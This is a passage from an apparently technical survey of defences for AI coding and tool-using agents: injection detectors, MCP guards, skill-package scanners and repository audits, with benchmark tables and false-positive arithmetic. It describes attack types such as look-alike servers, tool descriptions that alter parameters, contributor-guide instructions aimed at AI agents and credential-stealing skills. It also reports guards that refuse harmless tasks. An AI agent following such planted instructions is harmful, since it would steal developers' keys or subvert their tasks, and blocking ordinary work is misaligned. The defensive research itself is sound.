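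The best detector in the study, from Horizon-Labs, has only 308 million parameters. Its training data included injections planted in documents and tool results but didn't overlap with any of the benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Results for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 varied even more. It caught 69.4% in Liu's AgentDojo test but only about 2% of the injections aimed at a web-browsing agent in *WebAgentGuard* (2026). Developers therefore have to test a small detector on the kind of text their own agent reads.

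### Beyond fixed attacks on AgentDojo

PromptArmor's near-perfect scores date from July 2025 and come from fixed attacks. Other groups have since reproduced the scores on AgentDojo. In *AttriGuard* (2026), attacks on agents protected by PromptArmor succeeded an average of 0.54% of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent and 1.05% with Llama 3.3 70B.

The results are much worse elsewhere. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, ran PromptArmor on four benchmarks with Qwen3-max as the agent:

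| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0.8% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 22.4% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memories | 40.2% | 24.2% |
| AgentLAB | Several records that the agent reads over a long task | 76.3% | 60.3% |

Li and colleagues suspect that current models already know AgentDojo's wordings from training. AgentLAB also differs in a more basic way, because its attacks make the harmful step look like a normal part of the task and spread the justification for it over several records. A guard that reads one record at a time may find nothing out of place in any of them.

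Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defence against any particular attack is easy to build. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an automated search for better attack wordings, and 0.34% of the resulting attacks succeeded. Researchers have since let attackers adapt to a specific filter and shown that defences that score well against fixed attacks can fail, so Liu treats detection rates from fixed benchmarks as upper limits.

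A more recent benchmark, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, October 2026), studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The guard is Claude Haiku 4.5, which has no tools and must answer either "allow" or "block". It can read the user's task before the run starts. It can also read the context, meaning each tool's description when a server registers the tool and each tool result before the agent sees it.

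They tested the guard with four acting agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3) on eight types of attack. Each figure below is the average success rate over the four agents, from 20 runs.

| Attack | No guard | Guard reads user's task | Guard reads context | Guard reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools do not match their descriptions | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server changes its tools after start-up | 85% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
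| Agent reveals its internal list of tools | 95% | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Look-alike server | 90% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Look-alike tool | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Tool description alters the user's parameters | 55% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Tool description demands needless calls | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Redirected network connection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 80.6% | 50.6% | 53.8% | 41.2% |

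The context column is closest to environment vetting, which trusts the user's own request. There the guard stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It is misleading to compare this with the slightly better result for guarding the user's task. In the look-alike server attack, the server is hostile, yet reading the user's task alone cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 20%. At that point the guard can only end the run, so it must have refused most of these tasks outright. Birhan and colleagues did not measure false positives, so nobody knows how many ordinary requests the same guard would refuse.

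They attribute the remaining failures to attacks outside the guard's view. This is clearly right for the redirected connection, which never appears in any text. But it does not explain the two attacks that work through tool descriptions, because the guard read those descriptions and still made little or no difference.

Small differences in the table mean little because each agent ran each variant of an attack only once. The guard had some avoidable weaknesses. It read only a limited length of each item and never rechecked tool descriptions after registration. When the guard failed, the harness let the material through. A harness can instead treat a failed review as a refusal, but then work stops whenever the guard is unavailable.

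COPEX and AgentDojo test a guard against different attacks. An AgentDojo injection is a sentence that tells the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, and a strong model spots it easily. A look-alike server may not contain any such sentence. PromptArmor's result is therefore good evidence about injections like AgentDojo's but very weak evidence about look-alike servers.

### Refusing, stripping or warning

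When a guard flags text, the most disruptive thing the harness can do to the user's task is refuse that text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns a short message confirming the change. PIGuard gave this message the highest possible injection score. A harness that dropped the message would have failed the task even though nothing was wrong.

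Such errors add up over a task. If a guard wrongly flags a share p of clean results, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n results is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AgentDojo's tasks need about 3.5 tool results each. Liu found that ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of clean results. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one false flag in 71% of tasks, and the measured share was 69.1%. At PromptArmor's rate of 0.56%, false flags would affect only about 2% of such short tasks. But at the same rate, a coding agent that read 200 files would get at least one false flag in about two thirds of its sessions, so even a very accurate guard would be hard to use if every flag ended the work.

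Refusal also lets an attacker stop the work. Anyone who could add a suspicious sentence to the date library's contributor guide could keep the developer's agent from fixing the bug.

Stripping avoids both problems when the guard picks out the right passage. Shi and colleagues chose it for this reason, and the higher task completion in their results supports the choice. But outside text sometimes contains instructions the agent should follow. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails the user a login code and asks for it on a confirmation page. An agent logging in for the user has to follow that instruction, so a guard that removed it would break the task.

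The date library has many more such instructions. A contributor guide consists largely of them (run this formatter, add a test for each change), and some may address AI agents directly. AgentDojo's emails and bank records contain few legitimate instructions, so a guard's false-positive rate there probably understates the rate on repositories. A mistaken deletion can also go unnoticed, because the agent receives only the remaining text. The harness should log what it removes so the developer can check the log if the agent's work looks wrong.

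A guard that issues a warning leaves the text in place and tells the agent to distrust it. The closest evidence comes from defences that mark all outside text as untrusted, whether or not a guard has flagged it. When Shi and colleagues put delimiters around tool results, the agent completed slightly more tasks than with no defence, but attacks still succeeded 51.51% of the time, compared with 54.53% without the delimiters. Li and colleagues tested a similar technique called spotlighting, which cut attack success from 21.2% to 11.2% on AgentDojo but only from 76.3% to 74.4% on AgentLAB. A warning about one specific passage might work better than a label on all outside text, but neither group tested this.

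In COPEX, when the guard blocks a tool result, the harness replaces it with an error message that names the tool and gives the reason, so the agent knows something is missing and can look for another way to do the task. The harness should take the reason from a fixed list, because a reason written by the guard could carry hostile text to the agent.

The best response depends on the material. In the date library, the harness could strip a suspect passage from the contributor guide, since prose usually still makes sense with a sentence missing. Deleting a line from the setup script could break it or change what it does, so it would make more sense to refuse and ask the developer.

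### Time and cost

PromptArmor adds a call to a large model for every tool result. Li and colleagues timed 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, which took an average of 9.5 seconds with PromptArmor and 6.31 seconds without it, an increase of about half. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on the same runs. On long tasks, the guard should account for a modest share of the total cost, because it reads each result once, while the harness sends that result to the agent again at every later step.

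Small detectors are far quicker. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds per check for a small detector that caught 88% of English-language injections. Speed depends heavily on the server set-up, and the same model took 32.75 milliseconds in another configuration. Either delay would be too short to notice for most agents, so the main drawback of a small detector is the number of tasks its false alarms spoil.

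Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, try to avoid both costs by cleaning text only when it seems to be driving a risky action. The agent reads everything unscreened. When it proposes an action such as sending a message, a smaller model estimates how much each part X of the context contributed to that choice:

Δ(X) = log P(action | whole context) − log P(action | context without X)

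If removing a passage makes the action much less likely, Δ for that passage is large. The harness calls a cleaning model only if some outside passage has a larger Δ than the user's request. A developer can add a margin so that the harness also cleans passages whose Δ is slightly smaller than the request's.

They compared this with PIGuard on DoomArena, using Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. In DoomArena, an attacking model reads the conversation and tailors its injections to it.

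| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeding | Running time relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.57% | 88.87% | 1.00 |
| PIGuard | 55.13% | 5.57% | 1.16 |
| CausalArmor | 70.96% | 3.65% | 1.38 |

PIGuard stopped nearly as many attacks in less time, but the agent completed a quarter fewer tasks even when it wasn't under attack. CausalArmor kept most of the agent's usefulness.

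The drawback is that the agent reads the hostile text before anything checks it. By the time the harness cleans a passage, the agent may have repeated the attacker's instruction in its own reasoning, so CausalArmor deletes that reasoning too. Without this deletion, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. Only a risky action triggers the cleaning, so an injection that just falsifies the agent's answer to its user gets through, as it does with an action check.

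## Checking tools and skill packages before installation

A guard has to judge each tool result in the moment before the agent reads it. It can check skill packages and tool servers more slowly, because the user installs them once and the agent then uses them for many tasks. They are also harder to judge. Emails should rarely contain instructions for an agent, but skill packages are supposed to, and many skills legitimately need to run commands, use passwords and send data over the network.

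### What the agent installs

A skill package is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds a short description and longer instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts, settings and reference files. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in three stages. The agent reads the description when a session starts, reads the full instructions when a user's request matches the description, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them.

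Anyone can publish a skill on a public registry. ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, had 65,175 listings in June 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 78% of them had neither a star nor a comment. For most listings, an automated scan may be the only review a user can consult.

A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through MCP. When the agent connects, the server sends a list of each tool's name, prose description and accepted inputs. The agent uses the descriptions to choose tools. The server may run on a machine that the user cannot inspect.

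Suppose the date library's developer wants the agent to publish new versions of the library and finds a skill for this. Guo and colleagues distinguish three places where a skill could contain harm. It could be in a script, such as one that gives a stranger remote control of the computer. They found such code in a calculator skill, almost identical to code in a malicious Python package. It could be in the written instructions, which might tell the agent to install a "required" program from a stranger's website even though the scripts are harmless. Or it could be split between instructions and a script that can each look harmless alone, where the instructions have the agent prepare a file and the script later uses that file to do the damage.

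Kim, Song and Shin (2026), in *SkillMutator*, define the reviewer's task with this in mind. They write a skill package as

S = (M, E, A)

where M is the text of SKILL.md, E is the set of executable files and A is everything else, such as settings. The reviewer can read all three, runs nothing and returns FLAG or PASS. It should return FLAG when M, E and A together produce behaviour that goes beyond the skill's declared purpose and belongs to one of 13 harmful categories, such as data theft.

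Under this definition, the same line of code can be legitimate in one skill and malicious in another. A skill that publishes releases has to send the developer's access token to the package index, but a skill that tidies up changelogs has no use for the token, so the same line there would be theft. The definition has a gap because the skill's author writes the declared purpose. A skill that openly offered to upload the developer's keys to a stranger's server would be acting within its declared purpose, so the user still has to read what the skill offers to do.

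### Steps of an install-time scan

Security companies call the software that does this review a scanner. A typical scan with a language model runs as follows:

1. The scanner unpacks the package as inert files and runs nothing.
2. Pattern rules search the files for warning signs, such as commands that download and run code, access to stored passwords, or encoded text.
3. A language model reads the instructions and scripts together and judges whether the skill's purpose explains what they do.
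4. The scanner, or the registry that runs several scanners, combines the findings into a verdict.
5. The registry or the harness blocks the package, allows it or asks a person.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes step 4 at ClawHub. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, receives the results of three scanners and information about the skill's origin, then classifies the skill as "clean", "suspicious" or "malicious".

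A developer with private code may not want to send it to an outside service for scanning. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner designed for models small enough to run on the user's own hardware. Ordinary code first collects security-relevant operations from all the files. The model then reads SKILL.md and lists the abilities the skill should need for its purpose. Ordinary code attaches the surrounding lines to each operation, and in a second call the model decides whether the skill's purpose justifies the operations.

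On SkillTrustBench, a test set of 4,506 skills, this scanner caught 96.1% of the malicious skills and flagged 5.0% of the harmless ones. It caught only 29.2% without the list of expected abilities and 32.6% without the collected operations. The small model needed to compare the two, which fits the idea that harmful skills usually behave in ways that don't match their purpose.

*SkillsMetric* (2026) reports that pattern rules can check more than 100 skills a second, while a language model checks about one. It proposes using the model only for the roughly 2% of skills that the rules cannot classify with confidence, which would cut the cost about 50-fold. However, a skill whose harm is entirely in its prose may match no rule and so never reach the model.

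Scans of tool servers have less material to work with. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes the offline mode of Cisco's scanner for MCP servers, which applies ten sets of pattern rules to the tool descriptions and input formats in the server's list. Other scanners in the survey *MCP-DPT* (2026) also check the user's configuration for unsafe settings. But a tool list doesn't show what the server will do when the agent calls a tool. *MCP-38* (2026) also points out that MCP has no built-in way to tell whether a server has changed since the user approved it. Most error rates published so far are for skills.

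### Running the package in a sandbox

The scan described above is static analysis, which examines files without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what happens. If the release skill's script fetches a second program from the internet, a static scan can find the download command, but only running the package can show what that second program does.

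*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) combines a file scan with a trial run. Pattern rules first search the skill's files. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then spends up to 300 seconds trying out the skill in a container with made-up inputs, while the system logs its commands, network traffic and file changes. The agent's instructions forbid it to use real credentials, send data out or run unknown remote code. It skips any step that calls for one of these and records what it skipped. Finally, a group of other models weighs the evidence and returns a verdict.

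They tested the system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and varied the evidence that the judging models received:

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern-rule findings | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most, reducing both kinds of error. Models given only the pattern-rule findings flagged few skills. Raw counts of rule matches were a poor guide, since one large rule set raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and only 60 per malicious one. The sample is small, so the five false alarms are consistent with an actual false-positive rate of about 3% to 18%.

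One of those five shows how such errors arise. A skill for looking up research told users to install a vendor's program by downloading a script and immediately running it, and it sent a key to the service that issued it. The sandbox score was below the malware threshold. The report described the installation command as harmless in one finding and as remote code execution in another, and the final verdict was "malware" with a score of 92 out of 100.

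Dynamic analysis has two main drawbacks. It requires an agent with a shell to follow a stranger's instructions, so the agent's container must be disposable and hold nothing worth stealing. A run can also miss misbehavior that occurs only with certain inputs, with real credentials or after a delay, so Truong-Le and colleagues don't treat an uneventful run as proof that a skill is safe. They ran each skill once and did not test skills designed to evade their system.

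### Error rates on MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench, released in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious ones by working known attacks into the format of ordinary skills. Guo and colleagues kept only those whose attack registered when an agent used the skill in a sandbox. Another 703 came from public registries, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. These are the results for six of the twelve scanner configurations they tested:

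| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, LLM mode | Rules and model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a model catch far more malicious skills than rule-based scanners do, but they also raise far more false alarms. Guo and colleagues attribute both results to the way these scanners infer intent from what a skill does. Harmless skills also install helper programs, run shell commands and ask for access tokens, so the scanners sometimes flag them. Rule-based scanners look for specific signs, which many malicious skills don't contain.

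VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. The 4,000 harmless skills are popular ones from ClawHub that had passed the registry's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of ClawHub, reported that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the skills it scanned.

Attacks in prose were harder to catch than attacks in code. Cisco's static mode caught 46.9% of the attacks in code and 18.7% of those in prose, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% and 74.8%. In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of the prose attacks, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that even the strongest detector collapses on them.

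The ranking changes completely on the 703 skills from public registries, where VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% and AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most of them tell the agent to install a fake "prerequisite" that contains ordinary malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials, so its high recall would last only as long as attackers kept delivering malware this way. In *AgentTrap* (2026), whose attacks hide in normal-looking workflows, VirusTotal caught none of 91 malicious skill tasks, and the best outside scanner caught 50.

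Guo and colleagues also tried tools made for related problems. DataSentinel, the injection detector that missed nearly half of AgentDojo's attacks, flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Detectors of this kind look for instructions hidden in data, so they are of little use on skills, which consist of instructions.

SKILLLITE raised fewer false alarms than the model-based scanners. On MalSkillBench, it caught 86.9% of malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of harmless ones. It took 27 seconds per skill, compared with 97 for AI-Infra-Guard running on the same small model. On 157 malicious skills found in public registries, its detection rate fell to 73.7%. The skills it missed mostly did sensitive things that seemed to fit their declared purpose.

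### When scanners disagree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, or 31%. Exactly one scanner flagged 6,032 of these, and all five flagged only 33. Koc and colleagues found the same pattern among ClawHub's three scanners, where a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills and pairs of scanners agreed only slightly more often than by chance.

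The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware in files. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, looks for instructions and permissions that give an agent risky powers. Of the 206 skills with a final verdict of malicious on ClawHub, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 with a final verdict of suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged three quarters. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA and others for OpenClaw's foundation, conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks. But the model that gives the final verdict takes the scanners' results as input, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right.

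Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners with human judgement. Two experienced annotators labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' output and then resolved their disagreements. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators flagged, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose exact files could still be matched to the scan results, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

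Simple voting doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues paired tools that detect malicious code with tools that detect prompt injection. When a flag from either tool was enough, several pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged most harmless ones. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of malicious skills. One tool examines the code and the other examines the instructions, but neither checks whether the two are consistent.

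Giving the vetting model more context may help more than collecting more votes. Holzbauer and colleagues took a separate sample of 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 scanner had flagged, and had a model examine the GitHub repository around each skill. A release skill that handles access tokens looks alarming by itself, but much less so in the repository of an established release tool. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious after this check, which cost about one cent per case.

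The other 99.5% were not all proven false alarms. In the 15 cases, the skill matches its repository and the repository itself looks suspicious. Another 121 cases had weak support from their repositories, which should also be a warning sign under this method. The model read at most three code files per repository, and only about the first hundred lines of each. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem affecting one in ten. An attacker can also write a repository that matches the skill.

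### What counts as malicious

Every error rate depends on who decided which skills were malicious, and the datasets used different rules:

| Source | A skill counts as malicious if | A skill counts as harmless if |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Its attack registered in a sandbox, or two researchers confirmed it by reading the skill | It was popular on ClawHub and had passed the registry's screening |
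| ClawHub Security Signals | A model gave that verdict after seeing the scanners' results | The same model called it clean |
| After the Party | Annotators found a concern that a person should review | Its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate |

The third rule is much broader than the first. A skill that leaves a password in a log file by mistake could meet it. MalSkillBench's own rule is also broader than it seems, because a prose attack counts even if the agent in the sandbox recognised it and refused.

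Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, tried to merge 13 public collections of skills into one. They counted a skill as malicious only if its source had explicitly labelled it so, which excluded skills that were merely vulnerable or flagged by a scanner. They counted a skill as harmless only with reasonably strong evidence, so they left MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills out of their main set. After removing duplicates, they also dropped 34 skills that one source had labelled malicious and another harmless, leaving 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills.

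A simple classifier trained on the words in each skill's instructions wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources. When the test skills came from three sources it had not trained on, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in particular collections and treated unfamiliar skills as malicious.

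Scanner results from different benchmarks should not be averaged. Without its language model, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 91% in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, 35.6% on MalSkillBench and 2.5% on the three held-out sources. The tests used different skills and different rules for counting a detection. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert, while Wang and colleagues counted only serious ones and gave the scanner just the main instruction file. The set-up also affects results on a single benchmark. Cisco's LLM mode wrongly flagged 36.6% of MalSkillBench's harmless skills when Guo and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini, and 46.0% when Ou and colleagues ran it with a small Gemma model. A buyer comparing scanners should use figures from one test with one set-up.

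### Base rates and who handles the flags

Benchmarks contain about as many malicious skills as harmless ones, and registries usually don't. If a share p of packages is malicious, and a scanner has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 packages are malicious, which makes 100 malicious and 9,900 harmless. At the rates measured on MalSkillBench, the scanners would perform as follows:

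| Scanner | Malicious packages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, LLM mode | 93 | 3,626 | 2.5% |
| Sentry, full mode | 98 | 2,319 | 4% |
| Snyk | 29 | 203 | 12% |
| SKILLLITE | 87 | 505 | 15% |

About 39 in 40 of the Cisco scanner's flags would be false. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 36.6% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

The true share of malicious packages is uncertain and varies between registries. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. At that share, only 0.4% of the skills flagged by Cisco's LLM mode would be malicious. An audit cited by Koc and colleagues found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub during an attack campaign, or 12%. At that share, 26% of the flagged skills would be malicious. A scanner's flags therefore deserve more attention during a known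 attack than at other times.

These figures make the sensitive scanners a poor fit for individual users. A developer who installed ten harmless skills would almost certainly get at least one false alarm from Cisco's LLM mode, and would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Snyk's scanner would interrupt far less often, but it would miss seven in ten malicious packages, so the developer couldn't assume that an unflagged package was safe. Automatic blocking would also hurt skill authors by removing thousands of harmless skills from the registry.

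A registry is in a better position, because it can check each flag once for all its users. If a person needed ten minutes per flag, Cisco's 3,719 flags would take about 620 hours and Snyk's 232 about 39. The registry could first run Cisco's longer list through a second automated check. With the error rates of Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, about 79 malicious and 302 harmless packages would remain, which a person could review in about 64 hours. This estimate assumes that the two checks err independently, which is optimistic, since the same installation command may cause errors in both.

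*Do Not Mention This to the User* followed a similar sequence. Static analysis flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills, and sandbox runs reduced these to 762. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157, about one in five, as malicious. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the sandbox and the researchers examined only skills that the static analysis had flagged.

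## Auditing a code repository before an agent works in it

A skill package usually has a few files and one stated purpose. A repository can have thousands of files by many contributors, and an agent that works in it will run a good part of them. In the date library, a reviewer has to cover four kinds of material, which take effect at different times:

| Material | What could be wrong in the date library | When it takes effect |
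|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A settings file makes the harness start an extra program | When the developer opens the project |
| Documentation | The contributor guide contains an instruction for AI agents | When the agent reads it |
| Build scripts and dependencies | The setup script, or a package it installs, copies the developer's keys | When the agent installs or tests the library |
| Program logic | A small change makes the library accept some expired dates | When other software uses the library |

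The last column determines the order of the audit. Configuration comes first because it can take effect before the agent acts. Altered program logic can usually wait longest. A library that accepts expired dates does no damage to the developer's machine while the agent fixes its bug, so the reviewer has until the next release to find the change. But code that steals keys is urgent wherever it is in the library, since the tests may run any part of it.

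### Code that runs before the first prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, a coding agent typically asks whether to trust it. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines what can happen after the developer says yes but before they make their first request. In OpenAI's Codex, a tool server defined in the project's configuration started immediately. Claude Code automatically calls the version-control program Git at start-up, and a project setting could make it run a program from the repository instead. Neither case required the model to produce any output or the developer to approve a command.

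Patches fixed the two Claude Code bugs that Rashidi described. Datadog's cases are harder to eliminate because they rely on tool servers and project settings, which legitimate projects also need. Codex has closed one route by making the user approve the exact definition of each hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in a session. That approval doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook calls. Attackers already exploit developers' willingness to trust a project. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a malicious project, and the developers' code editor then ran a task from it.

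The reviewer therefore has to start outside the folder, in a harness that ignores the project's own settings. Even then, it can't work from a complete list of dangerous settings. Datadog Security Labs provides a search for common ones but treats matches only as places to investigate, because one file can refer to another and any program can give its own meaning to a setting. It mainly advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, even if a quick manual review finds no problems. Datadog sells monitoring for coding agents, but this advice doesn't depend on its product.

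The reviewer also has to inspect the exact version that will run. If a tool-server declaration is unpinned, meaning that it names a package without fixing its version, the harness may later download a version that the reviewer never saw. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a survey of coding-agent configurations, reports an unpinned-declaration rate of 24.5% among set-ups that use tool servers. In tests reported in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), agents differed more in whether they analysed a package before installing it than in whether they could, so a harness shouldn't leave this check to the acting agent.

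### Whether the reviewer should run the code

The analyser in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) takes the most cautious approach. It never runs or uploads the repository's code, and it never writes to the repository. Ordinary software lists the files and skips symbolic links, binary files, files over one megabyte and files that look like secrets, recording why it skipped each one. Fixed rules then search for five classes of flaw, such as passwords written into the code, and another program follows data from one function to the next. A language model on the user's own machine can explain the findings but not change them.

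Hostile text therefore can't cause this model to approve a repository. But the audit finds only what its rules describe, and none of the five classes covers an instruction in a contributor guide. An attacker could also put harmful code in a type of file the analyser skips, so a developer should read the list of skipped files along with the findings.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe tests of AI code review at OpenAI, where a model reviews every pull request (a proposed set of changes to a code base). When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many useful comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

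Running a repository's code to see what it does conflicts with the case for a restricted reviewer. If a date library's setup script steals keys, a reviewer that runs it may have its own keys stolen before the agent starts work.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Trębacz and colleagues report the combined effect of repository access and code execution, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed. Reading the whole repository is much safer than running it and may account for much of the gain, because a reviewer that sees only changed lines has to guess what the surrounding code does. OpenAI's reviewer also works mostly on code that the developers will run anyway, so running it during the review adds little risk.

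A developer can vet a stranger's repository in two steps. First, a read-only reviewer inspects the files. If it finds nothing serious, an agent runs the setup script and tests in a container that holds no keys and that the harness deletes afterwards. Truong-Le and colleagues found that, for skill packages, the record of a sandbox run reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, which supports the second step. Keeping keys out of the container is essential because it needs a network connection to install the repository's dependencies.

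A pre-flight check also needs a different threshold from OpenAI's reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers stop using a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a finding is worth showing if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0

Here p is the chance that the finding is correct, S is the cost it saves if so, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest chance at which a finding is worth showing:

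p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching an ordinary bug saves an hour. The reviewer should then report anything with more than a 29% chance of being correct. If the finding is a possible theft of keys that would take 50 hours to clean up, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer tuned for everyday bugs could suppress warnings that a security check should give. Nearly all the security warnings could then be false, so they would need a second automated check, as a registry's flags do.

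### GitHub's audits for ordinary defects

In October 2026, GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026) announced a scan of entire repositories. An agent explores the code within a fixed time limit, concentrating on the parts most likely to contain vulnerabilities. Each scan covers the latest commit on the default branch, so a developer whose agent will work on another branch would need a separate check. Only people with write access to a repository's code scanning can start a scan, so someone who wants to use the date library would have to make their own copy of the repository first. The announcement gives no error rates.

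A related GitHub feature scans pull requests automatically. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), its findings are advisory and can't block a merge, and GitHub warns that they may include false positives. The feature skips pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository that outside contributors usually submit changes from, so it is a poor defence against strangers.

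GitHub's Security Lab has published much more detailed results from its own audits. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the procedure:

1. A model divides the repository into components and records what each is for, where it receives outside input and what its users may normally do.
2. The model suggests types of vulnerability that are likely in each component, without checking whether they exist.
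3. A fresh session checks each suggestion against the source code. It has to give file names, line numbers and a realistic attack, and its instructions say that finding nothing is acceptable.
4. Security researchers check the results by hand.

The first step prevents many false alarms. For example, a tool meant to run its user's scripts is not vulnerable merely because it runs them. But in a hostile repository, an attacker may have written the documentation that states the tool's purpose. Skill scanners have the same weakness.

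The researchers ran the procedure on about 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, and got the following results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Issues suggested | 1,003 |
| Marked as vulnerabilities after the model's audit | 139 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 91 |
| Rejected by hand as false positives | 20 |
| Rejected by hand as low severity | 52 |
| Serious enough to report | 19 |

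That is about two findings per repository for a person to check, and one serious vulnerability for every two repositories. None of the 20 false positives was a hallucination. In each case the evidence in the code was sound, but the model had overlooked a protection elsewhere, such as one in the user's browser, or made a mistake that a human auditor might also make.

The audits were good at finding faulty logic. In the chat program Rocket.Chat, one service checked a user's password but didn't wait for the result, so it accepted any password. The model followed this error through several files, and the researchers confirmed it on a test installation. In the interview *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub says that models are especially good at finding inconsistencies, such as an access check missing from one place but present in similar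 ones. He also says that too many instructions can now limit what a model looks for, so his team drops any that don't improve results. A long checklist for the date library's reviewer might therefore make the review worse.

These figures show how often a flag was correct but not how many vulnerabilities the model missed, because nobody knows how many there were. GitHub recommends auditing the same code more than once, possibly with different models, since a second run can produce entirely different results. A single clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the code has no vulnerabilities. The Security Lab has continued to find vulnerabilities, and *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes some of them.

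### Sabotage planted in code

Most vulnerabilities are mistakes that nobody tried to hide, so researchers have to plant harmful changes themselves to measure how often a reviewer misses deliberate sabotage.

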